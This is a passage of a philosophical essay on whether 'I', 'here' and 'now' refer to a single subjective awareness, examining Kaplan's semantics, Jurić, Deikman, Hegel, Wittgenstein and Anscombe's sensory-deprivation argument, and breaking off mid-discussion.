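# Whether "I", "here" and "now" refer to a single subjective awareness, and whether that awareness is the core of consciousness

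## The claim and its four parts

When Ingrid Solberg says "I am cold here now", her listeners take "I" to refer to her, "here" to the place where she is and "now" to the time when she is speaking. Some philosophers and psychologists defend all or part of the view that these words have a more basic use, in which all three refer to the same thing. That thing is Ingrid's awareness, meaning the experiencing in which the cold, the noise of the tram and the thought of a thicker coat all appear. The full view adds that this awareness stays the same while whatever appears in it changes, and that it is what consciousness fundamentally is.

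The dispute draws on two bodies of work. Since the 1970s, philosophers of language, including David Kaplan and John Perry, have tried to state the rules that determine what words such as "I" refer to. A much older discussion concerns whether anyone who looks inward finds a self there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Consciousness* (2017) traces it from ancient and medieval writers, including Indian ones, to David Hume, who reported finding only particular perceptions, and Immanuel Kant, who held that the "I" of "I think" has the purely formal role of unifying experience. The view about "I", "here" and "now" applies a conclusion about inner life to the meaning of those words.

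### The terms

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indexicals* roughly defines an indexical as an expression whose reference can shift from context to context. If Tomás Vega says "I am cold here now" in Ushuaia that evening, he uses the same words as Ingrid but makes a different statement, about a different person, place and time. The encyclopedia's *Reference* (2003) describes reference as a relation between representational tokens and objects or properties, such as the relation between the name "Barack Obama" and the man.

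A token is one occurrence of a word, spoken or written. If Ingrid repeats her sentence at 7.31, she has produced two tokens of "now". On the ordinary reading, those two tokens refer to different times, while both tokens of "I" refer to Ingrid. On the other reading, if her awareness has not changed, all six tokens of "I", "here" and "now" refer to the same thing.

The view depends on distinguishing a "subject" from a "person". John Locke took a person to be a thinking being that can consider itself as itself at different times and places. For P. F. Strawson, a person is the kind of entity that has both states of consciousness and bodily characteristics. Ingrid is a person by either definition. A subject is whatever has an experience, and philosophers disagree about what that is. Galen Strawson, in *What is the relation between an experience, the subject of the experience*, separates three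 uses of the word. In the "thick" use, the subject is the whole human being. In the "traditional" use, it is an inner mental entity, which most people who believe in it think continues to exist during dreamless sleep. In the "thin" use, a subject exists only while it is having an experience. If we adopt the thick use, saying that "I" refers to the subject adds nothing new, since the subject is just Ingrid. The view under examination requires a subject in one of the narrower senses, or in a still narrower one.

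A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like for a subject to be in it. *Witness-Consciousness* (Albahari, 2009) gives the examples of experiencing the colour green and hearing the cry of a seagull. A thermometer registers the cold, but presumably there is nothing it is like to be a thermometer.

Defenders of the view distinguish awareness from the contents of experience. Contents are what a subject experiences, such as sights, pains and thoughts, while awareness is the experiencing itself. Albahari calls awareness "mode-neutral", meaning that it is common to seeing, hearing and thinking and not specific to any of them. Albahari also distinguishes it from for-me-ness, a proposed feature of every experience, which is that the experience is given to whoever has it. On this account, for-me-ness is a feature of experiences, whereas awareness is what observes them. Showing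 that every experience has for-me-ness therefore does not establish that one awareness observes them all.

Being able to distinguish awareness from its contents does not settle whether they are two separate things. People can distinguish a smile from a face, for example, without thinking that a smile could exist without a face.

### Four claims

The view contains four claims:

- The reference claim: each of the three words, in its basic use, refers to subjective awareness and not to a person, a place or a time.
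- The unity claim: the three words refer to one and the same undivided awareness.
- The constancy claim: this awareness is present and unchanged in every experience.
- The core claim: this awareness is what consciousness fundamentally is, and its contents are secondary.

The claim depends on the phrase "in its basic use", because nobody thinks that "I" in "I am six feet tall" refers to awareness, which has no height. The psychiatrist Arthur Deikman, writing in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* in 1996, sets aside the "I" of "I wrote a letter" and "I am a psychiatrist" and looks for another "I" underneath them. This rules out the easy counterexamples, but a defender of the claim still needs a way to recognise a basic use other than by asking whether the word refers to awareness in that case. Ingrid's sentence, "I am cold", is a difficult case. Her skin is cold, and she has a feeling of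 cold, but her awareness is not cold. If "I" refers to awareness here, the sentence has to mean something like "cold is appearing in this awareness", and it is not obvious that speakers mean that.

The four claims are largely independent, with two exceptions. The unity claim requires the reference claim, because three words that refer to one awareness must each refer to awareness. The core claim implies part of the constancy claim, because if consciousness is awareness, no conscious experience can lack it. The awareness may still vary, or be a new one each time. Apart from these links, a person can accept one claim and reject another, and several philosophers have done so.

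Someone can accept the constancy claim without accepting the reference claim. Advaita Vedānta, a school of Hindu philosophy, teaches that consciousness persists through all changes of experience and is the basis of all reality. Other Hindu schools hold that "I" refers to the *ātman*, the self beneath the changing person. But Ram-Prasad explains in *Situating the Elusive Self of Advaita Vedānta* that the *ātman* in Advaita is impersonal, and that the everyday "I" belongs to a constructed sense of self. An Advaitin can therefore accept a strong form of the constancy claim, and something close to the core claim, while denying that Ingrid's "I" refers to this persisting consciousness.

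The reference claim can also hold for one word and fail for another. In *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, Perry (2022) recalls that the philosopher Hector-Neri Castañeda counted "I" and "now" as essential indexicals because no other expressions can define them. He excluded "here" because it can be defined as "where I am now". Someone persuaded by this could accept that "I" refers to awareness but hold that "here" refers to the speaker's location. The reference claim would then be false as stated, and so would the unity claim.

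A position that rejects only unity is more contrived, but still coherent. If awareness always has three strands, a sense of being someone, of being somewhere and of the present, each word could refer to its own strand. Every word would then refer to awareness, and nothing about the awareness need ever change, but the three words would not refer to a single undivided thing. The words may also belong together for reasons that have nothing to do with awareness. Plumer (1993), in *A Here-Now Theory of Indexicality*, defines indexicals, roughly, as expressions that are equivalent to "here" or "now" or that refer by relating something to the place or time those words would pick out. On that theory, what indexicals have in common is their connection to place or time. An argument that "I", "here" and "now" are interconnected is therefore only a first step towards the unity claim.

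Galen Strawson's position comes close to reference without constancy, at least for "I". Strawson (2012) argues in *I and I* that "I" always refers to its user but not always to the same kind of thing. On Strawson's view, people sometimes think of themselves primarily as whole human beings and sometimes as inner subjects. In the earlier draft on experience and its subject, Strawson bets that a thin subject in a human being lasts about three seconds at most, and often much less. If "I", "here" and "now" all referred to thin subjects, which Strawson does not say, a slow speaker might begin "I am cold here now" as one subject and finish it as another.

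Yet Strawson, in *Self-awareness*, also endorses the common view that all experience involves a self-awareness that does not depend on reflection, though he denies that this includes any feeling of "me-ness" or "mine-ness". This shows an ambiguity in the word "constant". Every experience could include the same kind of awareness without a single awareness lasting all day, just as every page of a book can be white without being the same page. The constancy claim, as stated above, requires a single lasting awareness. It does not require that awareness to continue through dreamless sleep or a coma, because the claim concerns experiences, and by hypothesis there are none then.

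It is easier to imagine that this awareness is constant but not the core of consciousness. David Chalmers, as Albahari reports, once likened the feeling of being a self to a "background hum". Someone might detect such a hum in every experience and conclude that it is one more ingredient, fainter than pain or colour and no more fundamental. Albahari disagrees, and holds that this awareness captures the essence of subjectivity. That claim needs its own argument, because something can be always present and still be minor. A philosopher could also identify consciousness with awareness but think that awareness comes in short, separate bursts.

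### The two closest statements

Deikman (1996) and Jurić (2022), in *The Essential Indexical and Self-Consciousness*, come closest to the whole view. Deikman uses introspection to identify "I" with awareness, but doesn't make the same claim about "here" or "now". Jurić argues from what the words mean without any empirical detail, and treats all three as aspects of one self-conscious act.

Deikman's view differs from the claim in more than the number of words. He describes awareness as featureless and without spatial dimensions, which makes "here" an odd name for it. He does regard awareness as prior to its contents, which agrees with the core claim. He is more cautious than the claim about constancy, saying that awareness may vary in intensity but is "usually a constant".

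Jurić ranks the three words by dependence. "I" is primary and depends on nothing else, "now" is secondary because it depends on the "I", and "here" is tertiary because it depends on both. "I" refers to the "pure I", a notion Jurić takes from Kant and Edmund Husserl. The pure I is the bare subject of a person's mental acts, the same in all of them and nothing outside them, which makes it different from Deikman's ground in which experiences appear. "Here", in its pure use, refers to the subject's "hereabouts", wherever that is. On this account the three words refer to three aspects of one act, two of which depend on the first, so they are not three names for one thing. A defender of all four claims can borrow from both Jurić and Deikman but has to claim more than either does.

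### What each kind of evidence could show

The rules of language bear on the reference and unity claims. If a rule that assigns "I" to the speaker, "here" to a place and "now" to a time accounts for how people use and understand the words, then there is little reason to think the words refer to anything else. Facts about usage don't bear on the constancy and core claims, just as studying the word "water" would not have revealed what water is made of.

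Thought experiments about a speaker who has lost memory, sensation and any knowledge of the surroundings also test the reference claim, chiefly for "I". Such a speaker can apparently still think "I", so a person need not know which person she is to refer to herself. Most of the disagreement is over whether it also follows that she is referring to something other than a person.

The reference claim also faces a challenge from users of these words who may not be conscious. If something without awareness can produce a token of "I" that refers, then "I" does not always refer to awareness. Jurić would reject this case, holding that a machine can replicate the sound "I" but that the sound will then have no meaning. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on what counts as using a word and on whether the supposed user really lacks awareness, which may be hard to find out.

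Introspection bears most directly on constancy, but it can at best supply examples. The constancy claim covers every experience, including those nobody was examining at the time. If looking for a constant background helps to produce one, the examples will also be unrepresentative.

Reports of unusual states could be more decisive, because one genuine exception would refute a claim about every experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one candidate, thought insertion, a symptom of schizophrenia in which people report that other people's thoughts are entering their minds. It also cites work suggesting that some meditative practices and psychedelic drugs weaken the sense that experiences are one's own. A defender can answer that this sense is itself one of the things a person is aware of, and that awareness was present throughout, including awareness that the sense was missing.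 Miguel Ángel Sebastián resists concluding from altered states that some experiences lack minimal self-awareness, and argues that we must first clarify what minimal self-awareness is. Reports of unusual states also bear on the claim that awareness is the core of consciousness. Albahari reasons that if meditators can reach a state with awareness but no objects, that would suggest that awareness is more basic to the mind than the thoughts and feelings that pass through it. Such a state would show that awareness can occur without objects, but it would not by itself show that awareness is the essence of states that do have objects.

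Researchers can test the unity claim by studying experiments and patients in which a person's sense of self, place or time is disturbed while the others stay intact. It is hard to tell, however, whether such a disturbance divides awareness itself or only changes what the person experiences. Feeling that one is near the ceiling, for example, is an experience with a particular content, and contents can vary independently without dividing the awareness they appear in. Findings would count against unity only if they concerned awareness itself, and a defender who says that no finding ever could has made the claim untestable by this method.

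A theory of consciousness that puts awareness at the centre, and predicts results that rival theories do not, would support the core claim in a way that introspection cannot. A rival theory that explained phenomenal consciousness without such awareness would count against the claim. Neither outcome would settle what "I", "here" and "now" refer to, since people can talk about persons, places and times whatever consciousness turns out to be.

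## What the three words refer to under the rules of language

Kaplan's *Demonstratives* (1977) turned the ordinary reading of "I am cold here now" into a formal theory. He called the theory largely uncontroversial, saying that it only draws out the consequences of obvious facts, and much current work on "I", "here" and "now" starts from it. If Kaplan is right, these words do not refer to a single subjective awareness as people ordinarily use them. Those who claim they do have to find a fault in the theory or point to a use of the words that it does not cover.

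### Kaplan's theory

A context, in Kaplan's sense, includes at least an agent (the speaker or thinker), a time, a place and a possible world. A possible world is a complete way things might have been, and the actual world is one of them. The meaning of "I" is a rule that takes a context and yields a referent. Kaplan calls this rule the word's character, and the referent it yields in a given context the word's content. All English speakers know the same character for "I", at least implicitly, but the word's content changes with the speaker.

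Suppose that Ingrid is at a tram stop in Oslo at 7.30 in the morning, and that Tomás is on the quay in Ushuaia at nine that evening. The rules then give these results:

| Word | Character | Content for Ingrid | Content for Tomás |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I" | the agent of the context | Ingrid | Tomás |
| "here" | the place of the context | the tram stop | the quay |
| "now" | the time of the context | 7.30 in the morning | nine in the evening |

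The content of a sentence is a proposition built from the contents of its words. Following the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, we can write the content of Ingrid's "I am cold" as the ordered pair ⟨Ingrid, being cold⟩, and Tomás's as ⟨Tomás, being cold⟩. The first pair contains Ingrid herself rather than a description of her, which Kaplan calls direct reference. The rule for "I" determines that the word refers to Ingrid, but the rule is not part of the proposition, so she has not said that whoever is speaking is cold. If she had been cold but silent, the proposition she in fact expressed would still have been true, although nobody would have been speaking.

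Awareness appears in neither the rule for "I" nor its result. The rule does not require the agent to speak. According to the encyclopedia, "I utter nothing" is true in some contexts, which is why Kaplan writes of an agent rather than a speaker. The theory also contains no account of what makes something an agent, so someone could propose that only a subject of awareness qualifies. But that would restrict who can use "I" without showing that the word refers to awareness.

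The speaker's beliefs don't change what "I" refers to either. A man who believes he is Napoleon still refers to himself when he says "I", and Kaplan holds that no belief, intention or pointing at someone else can change this. By the same reasoning, Ingrid's conviction that her "I" refers to pure awareness would not make it do so. Kaplan adds that his theory is about what words mean, not what speakers mean by them. So a meditator may well have awareness in mind when she says "I", but on his theory she is conveying a thought about something else with a word that refers to her.

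### Why "I am here now" is always true

Even if Ingrid is lost, blindfolded and wrong about the date, she is right when she says "I am here now". But she could easily have been somewhere else. If her alarm had failed, she would have been in bed at 7.30.

Kaplan's theory accounts for both facts by separating two questions. The first is whether the sentence is true as Ingrid says it, which we judge by the world of her context. It always is, because Kaplan stipulates that the agent of a context is at its place at its time. The second is whether what she said could have been false. To answer it, we keep the content fixed (Ingrid, the tram stop, 7.30) and look at other possible worlds, in some of which she is in bed. Kaplan notes that requiring the agent to be at the place is plausible for contexts but not for arbitrary circumstances. The sentence is therefore valid in his logic, meaning true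 in every context, but what it states is contingent.

Likewise, "I exist" is true in every context, though Ingrid might never have been born. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kaplan concludes that she can know a priori, without evidence from experience, that she exists, even though her existence is contingent.

On Kaplan's account, "I am here now" is true whenever it is spoken because anyone who speaks has to be speaking somewhere and at some time. The unity claim could also explain this guarantee, since the sentence could not go wrong if the three words named one awareness, but Kaplan's explanation does not need that assumption. What Ingrid says is also contingent, meaning it could have been false, and this counts against reading the sentence as an identity. Kaplan holds that indexicals are rigid designators, Saul Kripke's name for terms that refer to the same thing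 in every possible world where that thing exists. A true identity between two rigid terms could not have been false. So if "I am here" meant that I and here are the same thing, Ingrid could not have been anywhere else.

### Recorded messages and maps

Ingrid records "I am not here now" on her answering machine and goes out. By Kaplan's rules the sentence is false in every context, yet a caller who hears it while she is out learns something true. In a footnote on such messages, Kaplan takes "now" to refer to the time of playback. He also reports Keith Donnellan's suggestion that if sound travelled very slowly, a language might have two words for "now", one for the time of speaking and one for the time of hearing. Alan Sidelle's *The Answering Machine Paradox* (1991) gave the problem its usual name.

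Philosophers disagree about what has to change. Albert Atkin, in *There's No Place Like "Here" and No Time Like "Now"*, describes accounts on which Kaplan is right that the words refer automatically relative to a context, but wrong that this is always the context of utterance. Stefano Predelli, for example, uses the context in which the speaker intends the audience to interpret the message. Eliot Michaelson's *Shifty Characters* makes the more radical proposal that the rules for "I", "here" and "now" themselves change when people begin to use certain recording technologies. Connolly (2017), in *I'm Here Now, But I Won't Be Here When You Get This*, leaves Kaplan's rules alone. On this view, the caller joins in the make-believe that Ingrid is speaking on the line, and this lets the message communicate a truth that isn't part of its literal meaning. Plumer holds that the playback reproduces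 a single use of the words, and that listeners treat the playback as if it were a new one.

Written notes make it harder to decide which time "now" refers to. Ingrid leaves "I am not here now" on the kitchen table for a flatmate she expects at six, and the flatmate comes home at ten. On Predelli's account, "now" refers to six o'clock. Other philosophers take it to refer to ten o'clock, or to nothing.

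Every serious candidate for what "now" refers to in this dispute is a time, whether of recording, playback, intended reading or actual reading. Ingrid's awareness would be a poor candidate, since she may be asleep in a hotel when the caller hears the message. In her message, "I" refers to Ingrid, "now" to the time when the caller hears it, and "here" to the flat, where neither of them is. *Deictic center split in delayed interpretation paradoxes* treats this mismatch as a split in the deictic centre, the point relative to which such words are interpreted.

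A defender of the reference claim can set recordings aside as derivative. Jurić does something like this, holding that a listener knows the recorded "now" is not the actual Now, which belongs to the act of hearing. Restricting the claim to basic uses is fair, but it concedes that the words can refer when the speaker has no awareness for them to refer to.

Kaplan credits his other awkward case to Michael Bennett. Someone points to a city on a map and says "In two weeks, I will be here", and "here" refers to that city. Kaplan classes this "here" as a demonstrative, a word that refers only with the help of a pointing gesture or something similar. In "I am in here", the word is a pure indexical and needs no gesture. Plumer imagines a parking garage attendant who points at the next space and yells "put it here". A driver who took "here" to mean where the attendant was standing could kill him.

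"I" has no matching use, because pointing never makes it refer to somebody else. Perry (1997), in *Indexicals and Demonstratives*, finds that "I" differs from "here" and "now" even when nobody points. The reference of "I" is automatic, depending only on who the speaker is. The reference of "here" and "now" depends partly on the speaker's intentions, because the words leave open how much space or time to include. In "I left my pen here", "here" probably means an office, but in "The evenings are cooler than you expect here" it may mean the whole San Francisco Bay Area. The "now" in "Now that we walk upright, we have lots of back problems" covers a long stretch of prehistory and history, but the "now" in "Why did you wait until now to tell me?" does not.

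Plumer disagrees with Perry about the size of the region. He holds that the pure "here" and "now" refer only to the place and time of the utterance, and that other words bring in larger regions. "The present century", for instance, means the century that overlaps with the present. On either view, "here" refers to something with a location and an extent. Deikman's awareness has no spatial dimensions, so it cannot be larger in the sentence about the evenings than in the sentence about the pen.

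### Attempts to tie the words together

"I", "here" and "now" seem to belong together more closely than "I", "red" and "seven". In the best-known picture of how they do, from *Theory of Language* (1934), the psychologist Karl Bühler drew two perpendicular lines and placed "here", "now" and "I" where they cross, at a point marked 0. He called this point the *origo*, Latin for origin. Speakers orient themselves from it and use words such as "there", "then" and "you" relative to it. Bühler also saw that the origo can move. A storyteller sitting in a kitchen can move it into an imagined scene and use "here" to mean a castle. Historians do the same with time, as in Perry's example of the teacher who says "Now Napoleon had a dilemma".

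Bertrand Russell tried to reduce all such words to "this", which stands for whatever the speaker is attending to at that moment. In *An Inquiry into Meaning and Truth* (1940) he defined "here" as the place of this, "now" as the time of this, and "I" as the biography to which this belongs. Of the definitions that link the three words, Russell's comes nearest to experience, since Ingrid may be attending to the cold she feels. But the cold is a content of her experience, so his definitions tie the words to something that appears in awareness and leave out awareness itself. The three words also still refer to different things, namely a place, a time and a biography.

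Plumer objects that "this" is a poor foundation because it is incomplete. It needs a gesture, a focus of attention or a noun to refer to anything, so no rule alone can fix its referent. He builds on "here" and "now" instead. On his theory, a token of "I" refers by locating a person at the place and time that "here" and "now" would have referred to if the speaker had used them in place of "I".

This order of explanation would be circular if "here" just meant "the place where I am now", a definition that Plumer quotes from Colin McGinn. Plumer replies that the two expressions differ in meaning, because the description, unlike "here", can pick out different places in different possible situations. Ingrid can truly say "Another place might have been the place where I am now", since she could have been at the next stop. Replacing the description with "here" gives "Another place might have been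 here", which is false, because "here" refers to the same stop in every possible situation.

Plumer also tries to accommodate Gareth Evans's remark that a person's ideas of "I" and "here" are two sides of a single capacity. In Plumer's version, a token of "I" can refer only if a token of "here" would have referred in its place, and vice versa. Despite this close connection, on Plumer's theory "I" still refers to a person and "here" to a place.

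Plumer admits that his theory would fail if a speaker could exist wholly outside space and time. He thinks philosophers need not take that possibility seriously at present, but he does not refute it. Someone who believes in a non-spatial awareness could object that he has assumed the point at issue. The theory shows how a person and a place can be linked without a common referent, but it is weak evidence against anyone who already thinks that "I" refers to something outside space.

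### Jurić's pure use

Jurić bases the argument on what the paper calls the pure use of the three words, a use without any experiential content. For example, a member of a search party finds something and shouts "Here!" without having looked around. The shout doesn't describe the place and amounts to "come to where I am". Jurić infers that being "here" is not a property of any location. An office is "here" for someone only while she is in it, because which place is "here" depends on where the "I" is.

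Jurić treats "now" in the same way. No date has the property of being now, and "now" is when I am. Jurić writes that "now" is entirely a matter of self-reference and not of time, and that "I am" is short for "I am now". The ranking of the three words comes from what a speaker can change. Ingrid can change what "here" refers to by walking into another room. What "now" refers to also changes, but she cannot control it. "I" refers to the same thing every time she uses it. An act of self-reference either occurs or does not, so "I" comes first. "Now" is when the act occurs, and "here", as the place where I am now, depends on both "I" and "now". Descartes's evil demon could deceive a thinker about where "here" is, or even about whether there is such a place, but not about its being now or about being oneself.

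In the last step, Jurić considers what "I" refers to when an intruder, knocked unconscious by a night guard, wakes in hospital with complete amnesia. The intruder tells the doctor, "I cannot remember anything", and refers to himself correctly although he has no name, face or history to go by. Jurić concludes that "I" refers to the pure I, the bare subject of mental acts, and asks why we should think it referred to anything else before the blow.

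Much of this is compatible with Kaplan. When somebody in an office says "here", the word can still refer to the office, even though nothing in the office makes it "here". Similarly, "the nearest chair" refers to a chair, even though nothing in the chair makes it the nearest, since that depends on who wants to sit down. Kaplan's rule never required speakers to know who they are. The patient is the agent of the context, so "I" refers to the patient, as it did the day before. The same rule explains why Ingrid's "I" never changes its referent, because all her tokens of the word have the same agent. A lasting person would explain this constancy just as well as a pure I would.

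Jurić does make it plausible that "here" depends on a subject, since a place is "here" only relative to someone, and a world with no users of these words would contain places but no "here". Jurić appears to see that this dependence does not give the words a common referent. In the paper's conclusion, Jurić puts "refers" in quotation marks when stating that "here" refers to the I, then explains that "here" represents the place where the I is located.

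Jurić also cites Wilhelm von Humboldt, by way of Martin Heidegger, as saying that some languages express "I" by "here", "thou" by "there" and "he" by "over there". Heidegger took this to mean that such words have a significance older than the division into adverbs and pronouns. A less ambitious reading is that people can use a word for a place to refer to whoever is in it. For example, an English speaker who says "all well at this end" on the telephone is reporting on herself, even though she and her end of the line are different things.

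### The substitution test

If two words refer to the same thing, we can exchange one for the other without making a true sentence false. Exceptions include quotations and reports of belief. Lois Lane, for example, may believe that Superman can fly without believing that Clark Kent can. The test therefore needs plain statements of fact. An ungrammatical result also doesn't show that two words refer to different things. "Here am cold" is ungrammatical, but so is "me am cold", although "I" and "me" refer to the same person. We can avoid this problem by using "this place" and "this moment" instead of "here" and "now", since Plumer regards "this place" and "this time", used without pointing, as equivalent to them.

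Suppose Ingrid's tram is five minutes away, so she can truly say, "I will leave this place in five minutes." If "I" and "here" had the same referent, "This place will leave this place in five minutes" would also be true, but it is false. The same problem arises if "I" and "now" share a referent, because "I existed yesterday" is true of Ingrid, while "This moment existed yesterday" is false. Making awareness the common referent does not help, because "I will leave here" would then mean that an awareness will leave itself, yet people leave places every day.

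The defender can reply that these are everyday uses, since catching a tram involves bodies and streets. In the pure use, the defender says, Ingrid sits with her eyes closed and thinks "I", then "here", then "now", each time thinking of the same awareness. Kaplan's theory does not rule this out. He says that the words on his list have uses he is not concerned with, or perhaps homonyms, depending on how one counts words.

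There could be evidence on whether English already contains such a use. When a word has two unrelated meanings, using both at once usually produces a pun, as in "the bank was muddy and refused me a loan". Ingrid can say "I am wide awake and wearing the wrong coat" without punning, which suggests that "I" does not switch from an awareness to a human being halfway through. This evidence is not decisive, because some words can change meaning mid-sentence without producing a pun. In "Lunch was delicious but took two hours", "lunch" refers first to food and then to an event. If Strawson is right that "I" sometimes refers to a whole human being and sometimes to an inner subject, "I" could shift in the same way. But his proposal concerns only "I" and gives no reason to think that "here" and "now" ever shift to refer to the same inner subject.

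Falling back on the pure use also supports the unity claim less than it might seem. Jurić, who has described that use in detail, does not make the three words interchangeable. The pure "here" refers to a subject's surroundings, which are distinct from the subject even when they move with it. This remains true even though one could argue that the pure "here" never changes either, since Jurić's speaker "carries" it from the office to her home.

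A defender could stipulate that in the pure use all three words refer to one awareness. Every substitution within that use would then succeed because of the stipulation. That success would not show what speakers meant before they adopted the use, or whether the awareness they are now naming is one thing. To show that it is one thing, the defender would have to examine experience.

### A shared origin and a shared referent

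Perry's rules all start from an utterance, but the words they cover can refer to different things. An utterance of "I" designates the person who makes it, and an utterance of "you" designates the person the speaker is addressing. An utterance of "now" designates the period of time that the speaker means and during which the utterance occurs.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach had earlier gone further and claimed that "I" means the same as "the person who utters this token". He analysed Martin Luther's "Here I stand" as, roughly, the statement that the speaker of a certain token stands at the place where it is uttered. Perry thinks Reichenbach was partly right, but objects that Luther was talking about himself and the place where he stood, not about his own utterance. The utterance connects "I" to Luther and "here" to the place, but neither word refers to the utterance.

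Similarly, a birth certificate records one event, from which we can read off a mother, a hospital and a date, but these are three different things. Bühler's drawing can mislead on this point because it places "I", "here" and "now" on one spot. The origin of a coordinate system is a single point, but it has a separate value on each axis, and a position in space is not a moment in time. "I" refers to whoever occupies a position, not to the position itself.

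A defender can still claim that awareness is at Bühler's origin, and that speakers can identify themselves, a place and a time only because they start from it. This idea is coherent and related to the debate about the essential indexical, an indexical that no name or description can replace without losing what explains the speaker's action. But it concerns what makes these words usable. It is weaker than the claim that they refer to awareness, and could be true even if all three words refer exactly as Kaplan says. It also needs to account for recorded messages, in which "I" is interpreted from the speaker's position and "now" from the listener's.

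### Hegel and Wittgenstein

Long before anyone wrote semantic rules for "I", "here" and "now", G. W. F. Hegel argued that the three words express something universal. In the *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807) he examines "sense-certainty", the view that the richest and truest knowledge is direct contact with this particular thing, here and now, before any concepts come in. Hegel asks the holder of this view for an example and gets "Now is night". He proposes writing it down, since a truth should lose nothing by being written. By noon the written sentence is no longer true. "Here is a tree" also stops being true when the speaker turns round and "here" is a house. Appealing to the person who sees the tree does not help, because another "I" sees the house and is just as certain. Hegel draws his conclusion because each time the particular thing the speaker meant has vanished, while "now", "here"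 and "I" remain and can apply to any time, place or person.

Kaplan's distinction allows a simpler account of how "now" persists while night gives way to day, though Hegel's example can sound like the constancy claim. The character of "now" is the same at midnight and at noon but its content is different, so what persists is a rule rather than an awareness. Hegel's point about "I" also fits badly with a private awareness, because he thinks "I" is universal in that everyone is an "I".

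In *A Spirit of Trust* (2019), Robert Brandom warns against a bad version of Hegel's argument, in which "this" must express something completely general because people can apply it to anything. The mistake is to confuse the word, which people can use repeatedly, with a particular use of it, which picks out a particular thing. Brandom finds a better argument in the text. An act of pointing happens once, so it can contribute to knowledge only if the speaker can later refer back to what she pointed out, as in "it was night then". On this reading, Hegel shows that "now" and "this" depend on other words that can preserve their referents, not that they have a hidden general referent. Brandom's warning also applies to Jurić, who holds that Ingrid's pure I and Tomás's must be the same because both people use "I" in the same way, although this demonstrates only that they share a rule for using the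 word.

In section 410 of the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein writes that "I" does not name a person, "here" does not name a place, and "this" is not a name. His point is that these words do a different job from names, which would count equally against "I" as a name for awareness. The remark therefore does not help the defender, though it may seem to leave "I" free to name something other than a person. Wittgenstein adds that the words are connected with names, because people use them to explain names, as when Ingrid introduces herself by saying "I am Ingrid".

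With Perry's terminology, one can agree with Wittgenstein that "I" is not a person's name and still hold that it refers to a person. A name belongs to its bearer by a convention about that bearer, such as the one Ingrid's parents established when they named her. When Ingrid says "I", the word refers to her by a general rule that it refers to whoever says it, not by a convention about her, so it can refer to her without being her name. Elizabeth Anscombe denied that "I" refers to anything, partly because she thought that if it did, it could refer only to a Cartesian ego, an immaterial thinking subject.

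## The argument that "I" must refer to something always present to the speaker

Anscombe's argument starts from Descartes's *Meditations* (1641). Descartes found that he could doubt whether he had a body, because an evil demon might be deceiving him about everything he sensed, but he could not doubt that he existed, because he had to exist in order to doubt. He concluded that he was a thinking thing, distinct from his body. In *The First Person* (1975), Anscombe pointed out that this conclusion assumes that "I" names something, and that the way Descartes knew it existed, through its own thinking, shows what sort of thing it is. Someone who says that "I" refers to awareness relies on a similar assumption.

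We can't reliably tell what a person's words refer to from what she can doubt. If Ingrid Solberg woke up with amnesia, she could doubt that Ingrid Solberg exists but not that she herself exists. This wouldn't show that she and Ingrid Solberg are two things, just as Lois Lane's belief that Superman and Clark Kent are two people doesn't make them so.

### Two uses of "I"

In the *Blue Book*, dictated to students in the 1930s, Wittgenstein distinguished two uses of "I". In "I have grown", the speaker uses "I" as object. She has to pick out a particular person, perhaps from an old photograph, and could pick out the wrong one. In "I am in pain", she uses "I" as subject and does not pick out anybody. Wittgenstein thought that because people do not recognise a body when they say "I am in pain", they wrongly imagine that "I" must "refer to something bodiless" that lives in the body.

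The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker later gave the feature that interested Wittgenstein its usual name, immunity to error through misidentification. Newstead (2006), in *Evans's Anti-Cartesian Argument*, defines it by the way a person knows something. A judgement "a is F" is immune if knowing in that way that something is F is the same as knowing that a is F, so that it makes no sense to ask "Something is F, but is it a?"

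Suppose Ingrid sees a red nose reflected in the glass of a tram shelter and thinks "I have a red nose", but the nose belongs to the woman beside her. Ingrid is right that someone has a red nose but wrong about who, so her judgement was not immune to misidentification. But when she feels cold and thinks "I feel cold", she cannot sensibly wonder whether it is somebody else who feels cold.

Immunity depends on the grounds for a judgement, not on its wording. Palmira, in *Questions of Reference and the Reflexivity of First-Person Thought*, borrows Annalisa Coliva's example of someone who looks in a mirror and thinks "My hair is blowing in the wind". She may be looking at another person's hair, but she cannot sensibly ask whether she is the one making the judgement. Likewise, Ingrid's "I" refers to Ingrid even when she is looking at the wrong nose, which is why her judgement is false. "I" therefore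 seems guaranteed to refer to the speaker in every use, even when the speaker misidentifies someone. Anscombe asks what could provide this guarantee.

### The sensory-deprivation tank

Anscombe imagines that she cannot see, that she is under local anaesthetic all over, and that she is perhaps floating in a tank of tepid water. She can't speak or touch one part of her body with another. She tells herself, "I won't let this happen again!" Her argument runs roughly as follows:

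1. If "I" refers, it cannot miss. Anyone who uses it correctly refers to something, and to the right thing.
2. Only an object that is present to the speaker whenever she uses "I" could secure this.
3. In the tank, no body and no human being is present to her senses.
4. She can still use "I" in the tank, and she means by it what she always meant.
5. So if "I" refers, it refers to something other than a body or a human being, and only a Cartesian ego will do.

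Noonan, in *The First Person and "The First Person"*, adds that we can also take away her memory of everything she has done. She would then have no description of herself to use, but she could still think "I".

Anscombe found the Cartesian ego intolerable, so she gave up the assumption that "I" refers. A defender of that assumption can instead accept that "I" refers to such an ego, or to something close to it. On this view, "I" obviously refers, and the sensory deprivation tank removes everything but awareness, so "I" refers to awareness. The defender can add that awareness need not be an immaterial substance, so Anscombe's contempt for the Cartesian ego does not apply to it.

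But this argument is too weak to establish the constancy claim. As Noonan stresses, Anscombe says that "I" would refer only to a "stretch" of a Cartesian ego, because only the thinking of the present thought is guaranteed. If she thinks "I" again a minute later, in the tank she has no reason to believe that she has referred to the same ego. Anscombe also asks how she can assume that the thought has only one thinker. Perhaps, she suggests, she is ten thinkers trying to think in unison and not quite succeeding, which might explain why she sometimes feels confused. Both questions remain open if we replace "ego" with "awareness".

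### Whether Anscombe denied that "I" refers

Anscombe writes that "I" is neither a name nor any other kind of referring expression, and most commentators take this literally. Peter van Inwagen, for example, understands her to mean that "I", like "if" and "however", doesn't refer to anything. He thinks a simple inference refutes her. Since Elizabeth Anscombe wrote *Intention*, anyone who can truly say "I am Elizabeth Anscombe" can conclude "I wrote *Intention*". The inference seems valid, and it is hard to see how it could be if "I" doesn't refer to anything.

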